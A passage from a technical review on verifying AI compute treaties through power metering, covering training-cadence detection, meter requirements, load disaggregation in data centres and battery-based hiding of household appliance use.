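$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right].$$

Suppose that training makes one rate five times as strong as the median in every frame. Each frame then scores $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. If the cadence stays at the same rate, the final score is also 1.6, well above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. If it moves to a neighbouring rate every third frame, the penalty for moving lowers the score to about 1.3, which is still above the threshold. Inference may produce a strong swing at some rate in one frame, but the next strong swing is usually at a different rate, and a path that jumps between them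 loses more in penalties than it gains from the swings.

The detector can find the best of about $10^{49}$ possible paths without trying them all, by keeping only the best path to each rate in each frame. This method, the Viterbi algorithm, is a standard tool for the hidden Markov models used in load disaggregation. The hidden state here is the current training cadence, instead of which appliances in a house are on.

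Following the drift in cadence lets a detector find many more of the runs that drift. A simpler test for one sharp peak in the whole record detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, 59% when the cadence typically wandered by 0.1 Hz, and only 23% at 0.4 Hz. The path-following detector found every run at those levels of drift and 96% at the most extreme level, 1.5 Hz. Each threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of compliant five-minute records.

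At that rate, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence from successive records. For each score, they calculated the share $p$ of 5,000 scores from simulated compliant sites that were at least as high. They then multiplied a running total by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ and raised an alarm when it passed 1,000. An average score shrinks the total by about 30%. A score higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two of those in a row would raise the alarm within ten minutes. Three of 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites produced a false alarm.

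Deliberate disguise lowered detection rates in all three studies, but the most effective methods generally slowed the operator's work considerably or required much more computing.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these numbers because it depends on how inference behaves, and nobody has checked the inference model against measured traces. The training model has better support because Ko and Zhu took its settings from published measurements. However, they had no power records from a full site to test it against.

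This problem is common in research on data-centre power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam looked at which kinds of model researchers had used to study which grid effects. Of the 33 combinations of model and effect with any evidence, 25 had no electrical measurements. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by H100 chips during training and inference ten times a second, about the rate expected of a treaty power meter. But they too relied on a model to scale the results up to a site.

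### The slowest meter that works

Kimpson and colleagues found their minimum of two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second, by gradually slowing the simulated meter. Detection stayed close to 100% at 20, 10, 5 and 2 readings a second. It fell to 33% at one reading a second and was no better than chance at one every two seconds.

The detector works with two readings a second, even though the cadence can reach 1.5 Hz and following a cycle properly takes more than two readings per cycle. At that rate, a 1.3 Hz cadence shows up as a false rhythm at 0.7 Hz, so the verifier would get the rate wrong but still find a rhythm. Many meters, however, filter out fast changes to prevent this kind of error. A meter with a sharp filter of that sort would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the detector's whole range.

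The limit on averaging follows from the earlier formula for how much of a swing survives in the averaged readings.

| Averaging window | Left of a 0.5 Hz swing | Left of a 1 Hz swing | Left of a 1.5 Hz swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99.6% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% |
| 15 minutes | at most 0.07% | at most 0.035% | at most 0.024% |

Half-second windows remove most of the strength of the fastest cadences, but enough remains for the detector to find 94% of runs. One-second windows also badly weaken cadences near 1 Hz, and detection falls to 32% even at 20 readings a second.

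The swing also has to reach the meter. Energy storage can remove it first, and other electrical equipment can partly remove it. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that suppressed at least 90% of swings at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the detector found only 45% to 63% of runs.

Many utilities already have meters of the required speed, called phasor measurement units, which report the state of the grid 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found that these units are highly effective for monitoring the slow oscillations that AI training sites cause, but less accurate for faster ones. The training cadence is slow by this standard, so a treaty power meter could use established technology. However, the operator would have to accept readings far more detailed than those that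 utilities collect from homes.

### Periodic loads that look like training

The detector looks for a steady rhythm, and training is not the only thing that can produce one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads:

- a complete training cycle that discards its result instead of updating the model
- the calculation of changes to a model without the step that applies them
- a non-AI calculation that repeats in a similar cycle
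- a power controller that switches up and down 0.4 times a second
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

The verifier had more help here than in the main tests. Three classifiers examined several features of each record, including the shape of the cycle, and separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. Yet all three classified each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

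Better software can't fully solve this, because a method that uses only power readings can't distinguish between kinds of work that produce the same readings. Faster sampling doesn't always help either, because the discarded training cycle includes the optimizer update that revealed training in the H200 recordings.

An operator hiding a training run has no reason to imitate one, so the practical risk is a false alarm at a compliant site. Some ordinary inference may draw power periodically, such as running a model through a large batch of test questions overnight, or using a separate group of servers only to process incoming prompts. Hardware can also cause periodic power swings. On a real A100, the chip's power management produced them at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied.

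Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle falls in the same range, so the rate alone can't identify the cause. The size of the site helps to distinguish chip controllers from synchronised training, because controllers on different chips aren't synchronised with each other. Across 10,000 chips, the power swings caused by the controllers should add up to about 100 times the swing on one chip, while those caused by synchronised training would add up to 10,000 times.

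Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could keep a list of each site's known rhythms. Physicists searching for gravitational waves use similar lists to discard signals from their own instruments. Making the list would require access to the site's hardware, and an operator who knew what was on it could exploit that knowledge. Another option is to compare suspicious readings with recordings of permitted work.

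Even correctly detecting a training run may not settle whether the operator has broken the agreement. Many proposals allow small training runs, which also produce a rhythm in the power draw. The verifier would then need to know how much computing the run involved, which the rhythm doesn't show.

### What slow readings keep

An ordinary smart meter averages power over 15 minutes, which reduces a 1 Hz swing to at most $1/(900\pi)$, or about 0.035%, of its size. In the *EasyRider* example, where power swings by 28 megawatts, the 15-minute readings would vary by no more than about 10 kilowatts. That variation would be almost impossible to notice at a site drawing tens of megawatts, and nobody could tell from the readings that a one-second cycle had caused it.

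The average power, the total energy, and the times when large jobs start and stop all remain visible. Slow household readings preserve the same kinds of information, but a training run is much easier to spot than a kettle because it can last for weeks and span thousands of 15-minute readings.

But a steady, high load doesn't prove that a site is training. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight H100 chips, measured once a minute.

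| Activity | Median power |
|---|---|
| idle | 1.86 kW |
| training an image classifier on small batches | 4.68 kW |
| training the same classifier on large batches | 6.26 kW |
| training a language model | 7.92 kW |
| stress test of the chips | 7.97 kW |

The power level during language model training differed by less than 1% from the level during the stress test, which performs meaningless calculations at full speed. The three training jobs differed from each other by much more. A verifier could tell from the power level that the server was busy, and could probably rule out a large run on a server that stayed near its idle power, but could learn little else. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training in hourly data as similar to a large, fairly steady industrial load.

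Starts and stops can also be misleading. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that readings from a meter where the site joins the grid don't always show why the load has fallen. A finished job and a switch to backup power may look the same.

### Why energy says so little about the amount of computing

Many proposed limits on AI training are set as a number of operations, so a verifier would want to estimate the operations performed from a total energy reading, but that estimate is very uncertain.

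The same amount of calculation can use very different amounts of energy, even when an operator isn't trying to disguise the work. Latif and colleagues trained two image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, going through them 200 times in each case, so the amount of calculation was roughly equal. Training with small batches used 123 kilowatt-hours, while training with larger batches used 30. The small batches kept the chips only 36% busy on average, so the job took five times as long, and the server drew power the whole time.

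The energy a chip uses per operation also varies. In their work on hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues found that one operation on an A100 took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. Most of this came from the format in which the chip stored its numbers, which changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of almost two, because they determine how many of the chip's switches flip. The researchers estimated that voltage also changes it by a factor of about 1.5, but couldn't measure this on their system.

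Even if the verifier knows the format, the energy per operation is uncertain. In the common 16-bit format, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion of these operations a second. If the operator truthfully declares work that uses 42% of this capacity, that work alone could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. The chip's background power is uncertain by another 41 watts, so the verifier can't confidently assign a total of 184 watts.

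Kimpson and colleagues based their worst-case figure on the operations that used the least energy in the experiments, about 0.51 picojoules each. At that rate, 184 watts could power about 360 trillion operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertainty is at its most unfavourable value at once, and because the lowest-energy operations were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. But they also built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the difference in work was 0.41 times the chip's capacity. The true limit for a verifier who knows only the energy and the declared format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

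More information narrows the range. If the hidden work has to use the 16-bit format, as serious training probably would, the worst case falls to 0.66. If the verifier can instead re-run the declared work on its own chips to measure its energy use, the worst case is 0.34. This requires knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, since voltage changes with it, and there is no ready way to check that speed from outside. Without knowing the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the worst case close to 1. The figure of 0.059 also requires assumptions about the type of model in the hidden work and the state of the chip.

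All these results are for single A100 chips under laboratory conditions. Cooling and power conversion would add uncertainty to readings at a site meter. Kimpson and colleagues don't give a bound for a whole site, where the operator could spread work over many chips in different ways.

The rhythm of the power draw can show that something like training is running, but not how large the run is. The total energy gives a loose limit on the amount of computing without showing what kind it is.

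### Could a site meter reveal details of the model?

The three detection studies identified the kind of work the hardware was doing. None tested whether a model's design, its trained weights or its users' questions could be recovered. Rahman and Tajdari call their counters privacy-preserving because the counters don't give access to a model's contents. But a lack of access doesn't show that the contents are safe. The meter in the German film experiment had no access to the television picture, yet its readings could be used to identify the film.

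Researchers have used other physical signals, such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions, to recover more than a model's design. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that also recovered a model's trained weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from information about which parts of a model were active. These results matter for any probe placed close to a chip, but no published study appears to have recovered model details from a whole site's power readings.

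A site meter would probably reveal less. A chip can change its power within millionths of a second, but its power supply smooths these changes. As a result, the load of a whole site takes roughly 50 milliseconds to rise or fall, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The fine detail in the H200 recordings changes much faster than that, so very little of it would probably reach the meter. The site's total also mixes the power of every chip with that of the cooling and the network.

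Power readings could still reveal some commercially useful facts. The average level roughly indicates how many chips are working, and the start and end of a long, steady load show when a large run took place. The cadence depends on the model size, the batch size and how the operator has divided the work between chips. The cadence alone can't determine all of these, but a competitor who already knew most of them might be able to estimate the rest. Changes in the cadence might also show how often a run slowed down or restarted.

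No published study has tested these inferences. A proper test would need power readings from a large training run whose settings the researchers knew. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.

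## Does load disaggregation work inside a data centre?

The training detector searches a site's total power for a single rhythm. A verifier might also want to split the total into separate computing jobs, as household software splits a home's total into appliances. Unlike the rhythm, this breakdown would show how much power a suspicious job used and for how long. It would also expose more information that the operator may fairly keep private, including the activity of customers who rent its computers.

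Household disaggregation relies on six assumptions about the loads behind a meter. The table shows how well each one holds for a site running one synchronised training job, for a site that many jobs share, and for the cooling plant. No published study appears to have tested all six at an AI site, so many entries in the table are inferences from research on ordinary servers and supercomputers. All entries are for a verifier who has one meter for the whole site and no data from the operator's software.

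| Assumption | One synchronised job | Many jobs | Cooling plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads add up | yes | yes between servers, not always within one | yes |
| There are few loads | yes, the job behaves as one | no | roughly, if a few large machines dominate |
| Signatures come from a known library | partly: the rhythm is typical, but its rate varies | only for programs that someone has recorded | partly: the machines are standard, but plants differ |
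| Loads have a few distinct states | roughly: computing and exchanging results | no | yes for machines that start in stages, no for variable-speed fans |
| Loads switch independently | no, but the chips switch together, which helps | no, a scheduler coordinates them | no, cooling follows heat |
| Labelled examples exist | few public ones | some, mostly from supercomputers | few public ones |

### Thousands of loads behind one meter

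A site's total power draw is the sum of what its separate circuits draw for servers, cooling and other equipment. But Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* that two jobs running together on the same server may not draw the sum of what each draws alone. This is because they compete for the server's memory and processors. A large training run usually has whole servers to itself, which avoids the problem.

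The number of loads is a bigger obstacle. A house might have 20 appliances, while a large data centre has thousands of servers, and most jobs use a tiny share of the total power. Latif and colleagues found that a server with eight H100 chips drew about 6 kilowatts more when training a language model than when idle. At a 50-megawatt site, that is a change of 0.012%. Finding it would be like finding a device that draws a quarter of a watt in a home that is using 2 kilowatts.

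A synchronised training run avoids this difficulty because its chips behave like one enormous appliance. Kimpson and colleagues accordingly needed only two terms for their simulated site:

$$P_{\text{fac}}(t) = P_0 + P_{\text{AI}}(t),$$

where $P_0$ is a fixed overhead and $P_{\text{AI}}(t)$ is everything the AI work adds to it. That is enough for finding a dominant rhythm. It doesn't help with dividing $P_{\text{AI}}(t)$ among jobs.

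### When one job stops, another starts

Hart's method requires appliances to switch on or off roughly one at a time, so that each produces a separate step in the total power draw. Servers produce far fewer such steps because they can stay on for months while the programs running on them change.

The programs don't change independently either, because a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, tries to keep expensive chips busy. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, modelled sites where the same chips handle both inference and batch jobs, which can wait in a queue. At intermediate mixes of the two, queued jobs filled the capacity that inference left idle, so total power varied less. It still changed rapidly over short periods, because fluctuations in inference demand affected it fairly directly.

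Individual jobs are hard to follow in a busy data centre's total power draw because the scheduler starts new jobs as others finish. If one job's power falls just as another's rises, the total may barely move. The same thing can happen in a house when a kettle switches off in the minute that a fridge switches on, but only by coincidence.

### Identical servers have no signatures

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2016) concluded in *NIPD* that no household disaggregation method they knew of would work directly in a data centre. One reason is that household appliances such as fridges and kettles differ in hardware, so each has its own power signature, whereas a data centre may contain hundreds of identical servers, and the power each one draws depends on what it is running. The other is that servers rarely switch on or off.

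Researchers wanted to estimate the power of each server in an older data centre that had no meters on individual servers. In place of the missing power signatures, they used software on every machine to record how busy its processor, memory, disks and network connection were. They then used a standard statistical fit to find the formula linking those records to the total power.

A simplified version with ten identical servers shows how this works. Suppose each server draws $w_1$ watts when idle and $w_2$ more when its processor is fully busy, with power rising in a straight line between the two. If $u_i$ is the processor use of server $i$, from 0 to 1, the total is

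$$P = 10w_1 + w_2\sum_{i=1}^{10}u_i.$$

At one moment the ten values of $u_i$ add up to 3 and the meter reads 1,300 watts; later they add up to 5 and it reads 1,500. The two extra units of activity add 200 watts, so $w_2$ is 100, and $w_1$ is also 100. A server whose processor is 70% busy therefore draws about 170 watts, although nobody has measured it separately.

When there are several types of server, the fit can't determine how much of the constant part belongs to each type. Tang and colleagues solved this with something like Hart's steps. They switched groups of 5 to 20 servers off or on and measured how much the total power changed.

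The researchers tested the method on 326 machines in 12 racks, using a power reading every two seconds from the site's backup-power system. Their best formula estimated the power of a rack with an average error of 2.18%. For single servers, the error was 9.6% when idle and 7.5% at full load. These single-server figures are less certain because the servers had no meters, so the researchers compared their estimates with reference values for idle and full power. Using the reading for one rack instead of the whole data centre reduced both errors to about 6%.

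These are good results for an operator managing its own machines. The weakness for a verifier is that the activity reports come from software the operator controls. Suppose the ten servers share their meter with two undeclared ones that together draw a constant 300 watts. The meter now reads 1,600 and 1,800 watts instead of 1,300 and 1,500. The fit still puts $w_2$ at 100 but raises $w_1$ to 130, so it spreads the hidden power evenly over the declared servers and nothing looks wrong. Tang and colleagues observed a harmless version of this effect, in which the method counted the power used by network switches and lost in cables as server power, making its estimates slightly too high.

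A verifier could catch this trick by having the operator switch off a few idle declared servers. According to the fit, the total should fall by 130 watts per server, but it would fall by only 100. A constant hidden load is the easiest case to catch, however. An operator could also falsify the reports so that a server running a hidden job appeared to be running a declared one.

### WattScope: splitting a server's power between its jobs

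The most direct transfer of household disaggregation to data centres is *WattScope* (2023), by Guan, Bashir, Irwin and Shenoy. It adapts a machine-learning method developed for buildings to readings from server and rack power meters. The method was meant to show operators how much energy each application on a shared server uses, without installing anything on the servers.

Computing jobs might be easier to separate than appliances because their power use can be more predictable. A web service, for example, may follow the same daily cycle every weekday, which makes it more predictable than a kettle. In an analysis of records of about 2.7 million jobs from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, taken at five-minute intervals, the typical job drew little power, varied little and often repeated a regular pattern.

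The adapted method's error was often below 10% of the power it was estimating. On about 1,100 servers in a set of Google records, the error averaged about 9%. In a harder test with five jobs, it was 22%, compared with 32.5% for a baseline method.

The errors are low partly because the jobs draw such steady power. A program that always predicts a job's average power would also have a small error, just as one that always predicts "off" would be highly accurate for a kettle. The comparison with the baseline is therefore more informative than the 9%.

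Two features of the study matter more for a treaty. The method needs information from the scheduler, which belongs to the operator. The cloud records also contained no power measurements for individual jobs, so the researchers calculated each job's power from its processor and memory use. These estimates may leave out effects that a meter would record, such as the interference between jobs that Köhler and colleagues describe.

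*WattScope* also covers only servers with ordinary processors, so it offers little evidence about AI chips. Readings averaged over five minutes would hide the training cadence. A job that uses thousands of chips runs across many servers, so an observer would have to add up its share of many meters' readings. No later study appears to have repeated the test with measured power from AI chips. More recent work on these chips has mostly tried to recognise a job from its own load curve, which is easier than first extracting that curve from a total.

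### Recognising supercomputer programs

Supercomputer managers also want to know what their machines are doing. In 2014, researchers were found to have used a computer owned by the US National Science Foundation to mine digital currency. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether a single power sensor could detect such misuse.

Researchers attached a sensor to the electricity supply of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 scientific test programs 50 times each and discarded two that finished too quickly. They then trained a random forest to recognise the remaining ten from eight-second stretches of the recording.

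When a program ran alone on the rack, the classifier's results varied widely between programs. It got perfect scores on three programs and F1 scores of at least 0.89 on another three, but it found only 3% of the examples of a program called CG, which it confused with other programs whose current looked similar.

To imitate a busy rack, Copos and Peisert added recordings of other programs to the recording of the program they were looking for. This is a fair substitute on that machine because each server ran only one program at a time and the currents of separate servers add up. Average accuracy fell as they added programs, but it stayed within 15% to 20% of an upper limit they estimated from how much of the original signal survived in the mixture. Better software could therefore have recovered only part of the loss.

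The programs that used the most computing power stayed easiest to recognise as more programs ran at once. The classifier still recognised one of them with about 93% precision and recall when ten others were running. A large training run would have the same advantage, but a small one would be among the first loads to become unrecognisable.

Köhler and colleagues repeated the experiment on a single server of a different make, using a wall-socket meter that took 200 readings a second. Their classifier scored 98% (F1) on six programs when the settings stayed the same. It scored 85% on another version of the programs when the number of parallel processes varied. It also told the two versions apart with a score of 88%, although both performed the same calculations. A signature may therefore reflect how a program is written rather than the task it performs, though Köhler and colleagues caution that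 the classifier may have learned quirks of the particular code. They did not test several programs running at once, or the server's accelerator cards.

Long jobs can also change behaviour partway through, but earlier power signatures described only a whole recording. So Granados, Probst and colleagues (2016), in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, divided power recordings into phases and matched each phase to a known program. They tested this on 388 recordings of 21 programs.

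### What 200,000 real jobs looked like

These experiments used short lists of test programs. *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) examines a year of real work on Summit, a US supercomputer that used graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

1. They averaged each server's power over ten-second windows.
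2. They used the scheduler's logs to find which servers had run each job, and averaged across those servers to get one load curve per job.
3. They described each curve with 186 features, such as how often power rose by 100 to 200 watts in the first quarter of the job.
4. A neural network compressed these features to ten numbers, and a clustering program grouped jobs whose numbers were close together.

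Of roughly 200,000 jobs, about 60,000 fell into 119 groups with a clear common pattern. The rest were in groups with fewer than 50 members or mixed patterns, or in no group. The researchers' library therefore had no clear category for about 70% of the jobs, even though each job had its own load curve.

The groups are also based on how jobs use power, so jobs that do different work can share a group. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs, for example, fell into the same broad category, high-power and compute-intensive. The ten-second windows would have removed nearly all of any one-second rhythm that might have helped to separate them.

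Faster readings from GPUs allow other kinds of signature. *Minos* (2026) describes a method that groups programs by how often they cause power spikes of different sizes. A spike is a moment when a chip exceeds its rated limit. Like the Summit study, the method starts with readings for individual workloads, which a site meter doesn't provide.

### A library of permitted work

A verifier could record the work that the operator has declared and raise an alarm whenever later readings differ from those recordings, without having to name every program. Kimpson tested this approach on a single H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The recordings covered a small language model reading prompts and generating text, and the idle chip.

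The test included 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. The software had been given no examples of training, but it detected every episode, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The supercomputer studies had assumed that nobody was trying to hide anything. This test included several kinds of disguised training, although none was tuned to defeat this detector.

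The method depended entirely on the quality of the library. When Kimpson left out the recordings of the idle chip, the software's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. That mistake is easy to notice, but a little training in the library can go undetected. The alarm threshold came from 340 five-second recordings of declared work, and adding 18 recordings of training raised it enough to hide the best-disguised run completely. The software didn't raise more false alarms, so a verifier would have had no warning.

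Signatures also changed from day to day. A library recorded in a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise recordings over several days and make sure the operator wasn't training at the same time. They would also have to record every kind of declared work, which could be a long list at a site serving many models to many customers. The experiment did not test a probe that measures several chips at once, so it doesn't show that the method would work at a rack, let alone at a site meter.

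Labelled examples from other sites could help develop disaggregation software. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released monitoring logs from known jobs on a computing cluster for this purpose. The logs are useful for comparing methods, but the day-to-day changes on a single chip suggest that a verifier would still need recordings from the site being monitored.

### The cooling plant

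Most of these studies avoid the cooling plant. Tang and colleagues excluded it, and Kimpson and colleagues treated it as part of the fixed overhead. Treating cooling as fixed is reasonable when analysing a one-second rhythm, because temperatures change slowly, but less reasonable when dividing up a site's energy use over a day.

Some cooling equipment resembles a household appliance. A plant can start its chillers, the machines that cool its water, one at a time, and each start produces a step in total power. A chiller that draws 300 kilowatts would raise the total as much as 50 eight-chip servers going from idle to training a language model. Variable-speed fans and pumps belong to the class that Hart found hardest to disaggregate, because their power changes smoothly.

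Cooling power also depends on the computers' heat and the weather, so it isn't independent of the load the verifier is trying to measure. *Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes a way to fit whole-site models that accounts for such difficulties. It sorts the properties of the computing, cooling and protective equipment by how well the available measurements can recover them, without assuming that measurements at the grid connection can determine them all.

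The nearest precedent is research on offices and other commercial buildings. *A comparison of non-intrusive load monitoring methods for commercial and residential buildings* (2014) reported that commercial loads differ from household ones in energy use and behaviour, and that researchers had largely neglected them. For a treaty, adding a second meter to the cooling plant's supply would probably be simpler than improving the disaggregation software. The verifier could subtract that meter's readings from the total, and the readings would reveal little about the computing beyond the heat it produces.

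### Which sites are easier to read than a house?

Detecting whether a site is running one large synchronised job is easier than disaggregating a household's load. Four of the six household assumptions hold at least roughly if the whole job is treated as one load. The assumption of independent switching fails in a way that helps the verifier, and knowing the general form of the job's power rhythm partly makes up for the lack of labelled examples.

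Disaggregation is harder at a data centre shared by many jobs than in a house. The data centre has far more loads, they run on identical hardware, and the scheduler fills the gaps that would otherwise show where one job ends. The methods that worked best at such sites also used server activity reports or scheduler logs, and a verifier can't simply trust either. Mixing many jobs behind one meter therefore does well on the secrecy test for a protection but badly on the verification test.

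Meters on individual racks would give the verifier fewer loads to separate, but they would also reveal more about each customer. Many real sites will fall between the two extremes, with a training run among many smaller jobs. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training runs that dominated their site. It is still an open question how small a share of the total load a run could be before it could no longer be detected from a site meter. The answer would show how well an operator could hide training at a busy shared site.

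## How well does a household battery hide appliance use?

A household can install a battery between the meter and its appliances, then charge and discharge it so that the power drawn from the grid no longer follows appliance use. This technique is called battery-based load hiding. The bill stays correct, and the utility doesn't have to replace the meter.

### What the controller decides

At each time step, a controller measures the household's demand and the battery's charge, then chooses how much energy to draw from the grid. If $x_t$ is the demand in step $t$, $y_t$ is the energy drawn from the grid and $s_t$ is the charge at the start of the step, then a battery without losses obeys

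$$s_{t+1} = s_t + y_t - x_t.$$

The meter records only $y_t$. The controller can choose any value of $y_t$ that keeps the battery's charge between zero and its capacity $B$, as long as the battery can charge or discharge fast enough.

Suppose a house draws 300 watts in the background and the controller tries to hold the meter reading at 500 watts, so the battery normally charges at 200 watts. When someone switches on a 2,000-watt kettle, demand rises to 2,300 watts and the battery supplies 1,800 watts, which keeps the reading at 500. Boiling for three minutes drains 90 watt-hours from the battery. It then recharges at 200 watts for 27 minutes, during which the meter still reads 500 watts.

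This works until the battery is full, empty or not powerful enough, and control algorithms differ mainly in what they do then.

### Holding the reading constant

The simplest algorithm, best-effort, keeps the meter reading at its previous level whenever it can. However, *Load Shaping Based Privacy Protection in Smart Grids* (2020) explains that appliance signatures reappear in the readings as soon as the battery is full or empty.

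*Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring* (McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello, 2011) presents Non-Intrusive Load Leveling (NILL), an algorithm meant to keep meter readings flat. It switches between three target levels.

1. In normal operation, it holds the reading at a steady target.
2. If the charge drops below 20% while demand is above the target, it raises the reading to the highest rate at which the battery can safely charge, and keeps it there until the charge reaches 80%.
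3. If the charge passes 90% while demand is below the target, it sets the reading slightly below the current demand, so that the battery drains slowly. It returns to normal when demand rises.
4. Each time it enters one of these recovery states, it moves the steady target halfway towards the average demand since the last one.

The researchers simulated NILL with a 6-kilowatt-hour battery, using one-second readings from four American homes over 29 to 61 days each. NILL removed 91% to 94% of the changes in the readings and about 95% to 97% of the matched pairs of "on" and "off" steps that Hart's method relies on. Only 1.1 to 5.9 useful pairs a day from real appliances remained.

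That last figure leaves out changes of less than about 60 watts. McLaughlin and colleagues excluded them because a controller could easily imitate them, though the simulated controller didn't. With the small changes included, their data contain between 91 and 263 real pairs a day. Many of these probably came from standby devices and the inner workings of appliances, but a 40-watt lamp can also show that someone is at home. The researchers also counted steps instead of running disaggregation software on the altered readings, so they measured how much evidence NILL removed but didn't test how many appliances an observer could still identify.

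The protection was also uneven over time. The simulated batteries spent only 7% to 9% of the time recovering from a low charge, yet 24% to 57% of the surviving changes occurred then. Heavy use drains the battery, so it tends to run out when residents are most active.

An observer who knows the algorithm may learn more. A sudden burst of steps suggests the battery is nearly empty, and from then on the observer can try to track its charge. When NILL is draining a full battery, the reading is only a little below the true demand. McLaughlin and colleagues expected software designed with NILL in mind to recover more than existing software, but they didn't know how much more.

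### Rounding the reading to steps

Researchers soon found such an attack. According to *Thwarting Nonintrusive Occupancy Detection Attacks from Smart Meters* (Man, Yang and colleagues, 2017), it recovers the exact size of changes in demand and is effective against NILL. Such an attack could exploit the battery's limited power. Suppose the battery in the kettle example can supply only 1,000 watts. When demand jumps to 2,300 watts, a controller trying to keep the reading flat discharges the battery at full power, and the reading rises to 1,300 watts. An observer who knows the battery's limit can add 1,000 watts to get the true demand.

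Yang, Li and colleagues (2012) proposed a different approach, called stepping, in *Minimizing private data disclosures in the smart grid*. Man and colleagues explain that stepping was meant to prevent this attack.

Stepping allows only meter readings that are multiples of the battery's maximum power. If demand is 2,300 watts, a 1,000-watt battery can either discharge at 300 watts, which produces a reading of 2,000, or charge at 700 watts, which produces a reading of 3,000. An observer who sees 3,000 watts learns only that demand is between 2,000 and 4,000.

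The controller still has to choose between the upper and the lower step. Arzamasov, Schwerdt and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Measures and Storage Technologies for Battery-Based Load Hiding*, describe three ways of doing so:

- *Lazy stepping* keeps the reading where it is for as long as possible. When it has to move, one version lets the battery's charge decide and another chooses at random.
- *Lazy charging* fills the battery completely, then empties it completely, which reduces the number of charging cycles.
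- *Random charging* makes a new random choice at every step, and the fuller the battery is, the more likely it is to discharge.

Egarter, Prokop and Elmenreich (2014), in *Load Hiding of Household's Power Demand*, tested the random version of lazy stepping against disaggregation software. They used two weeks of one-second readings from seven appliances in a retired couple's home and simulated 12-volt batteries of several sizes. The table shows how often the software correctly identified whether an appliance was on or off.

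| Battery | Television | Fridge | Coffee machine | Kettle | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 kWh | 56% | 69% | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| 1.2 kWh | 5% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 74% |
| 4.8 kWh | 12% | 42% | 89% | 99% | 74% |

Egarter and colleagues conclude that the battery hides small loads well and large ones poorly. This is because the 1.2-kilowatt-hour model could charge or discharge at only about 360 watts, so the readings moved in steps of that size. A 160-watt television draws less than one step, but a 1,700-watt kettle moves the reading by four or five steps.

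However, the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Always answering "off" would also score very highly for the kettle, so the table can't show whether the software detected it. The 5% for the television is hard to interpret because anyone who reversed every answer would be right 95% of the time. The clearest result is that average accuracy stopped falling once the battery held 1.2 kilowatt-hours, even with batteries up to four times that size.

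### Measuring the leak

Counts of steps and accuracy scores depend on the software an observer happens to use. Mutual information avoids this by measuring how much the readings could tell any observer, including one who knows exactly how the controller works. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

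A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the demand and the readings is the uncertainty about the demand that the readings remove:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the readings. It is zero if the readings say nothing about demand, and equals $H(X)$ if they reveal it completely.

Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, used this to define the leakage rate. Over $T$ steps it is

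$$L_T = \frac{1}{T}\, I(X_1,\dots,X_T, S_1;\, Y_1,\dots,Y_T),$$

where $S_1$ is the battery's initial charge. Over a long period the initial charge hardly matters, and $L_T$ is the average number of bits about demand that each reading gives away. Earlier researchers had calculated the leakage of particular policies (rules for choosing the draw). Li and colleagues looked for the policy with the lowest leakage.

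### The smallest case

Suppose a household's demand in each time step is 0 or 1 unit with equal probability, independent of earlier steps, and its battery holds one unit. Without the battery, every meter reading would equal the demand, so the leakage rate would be 1 bit per step.

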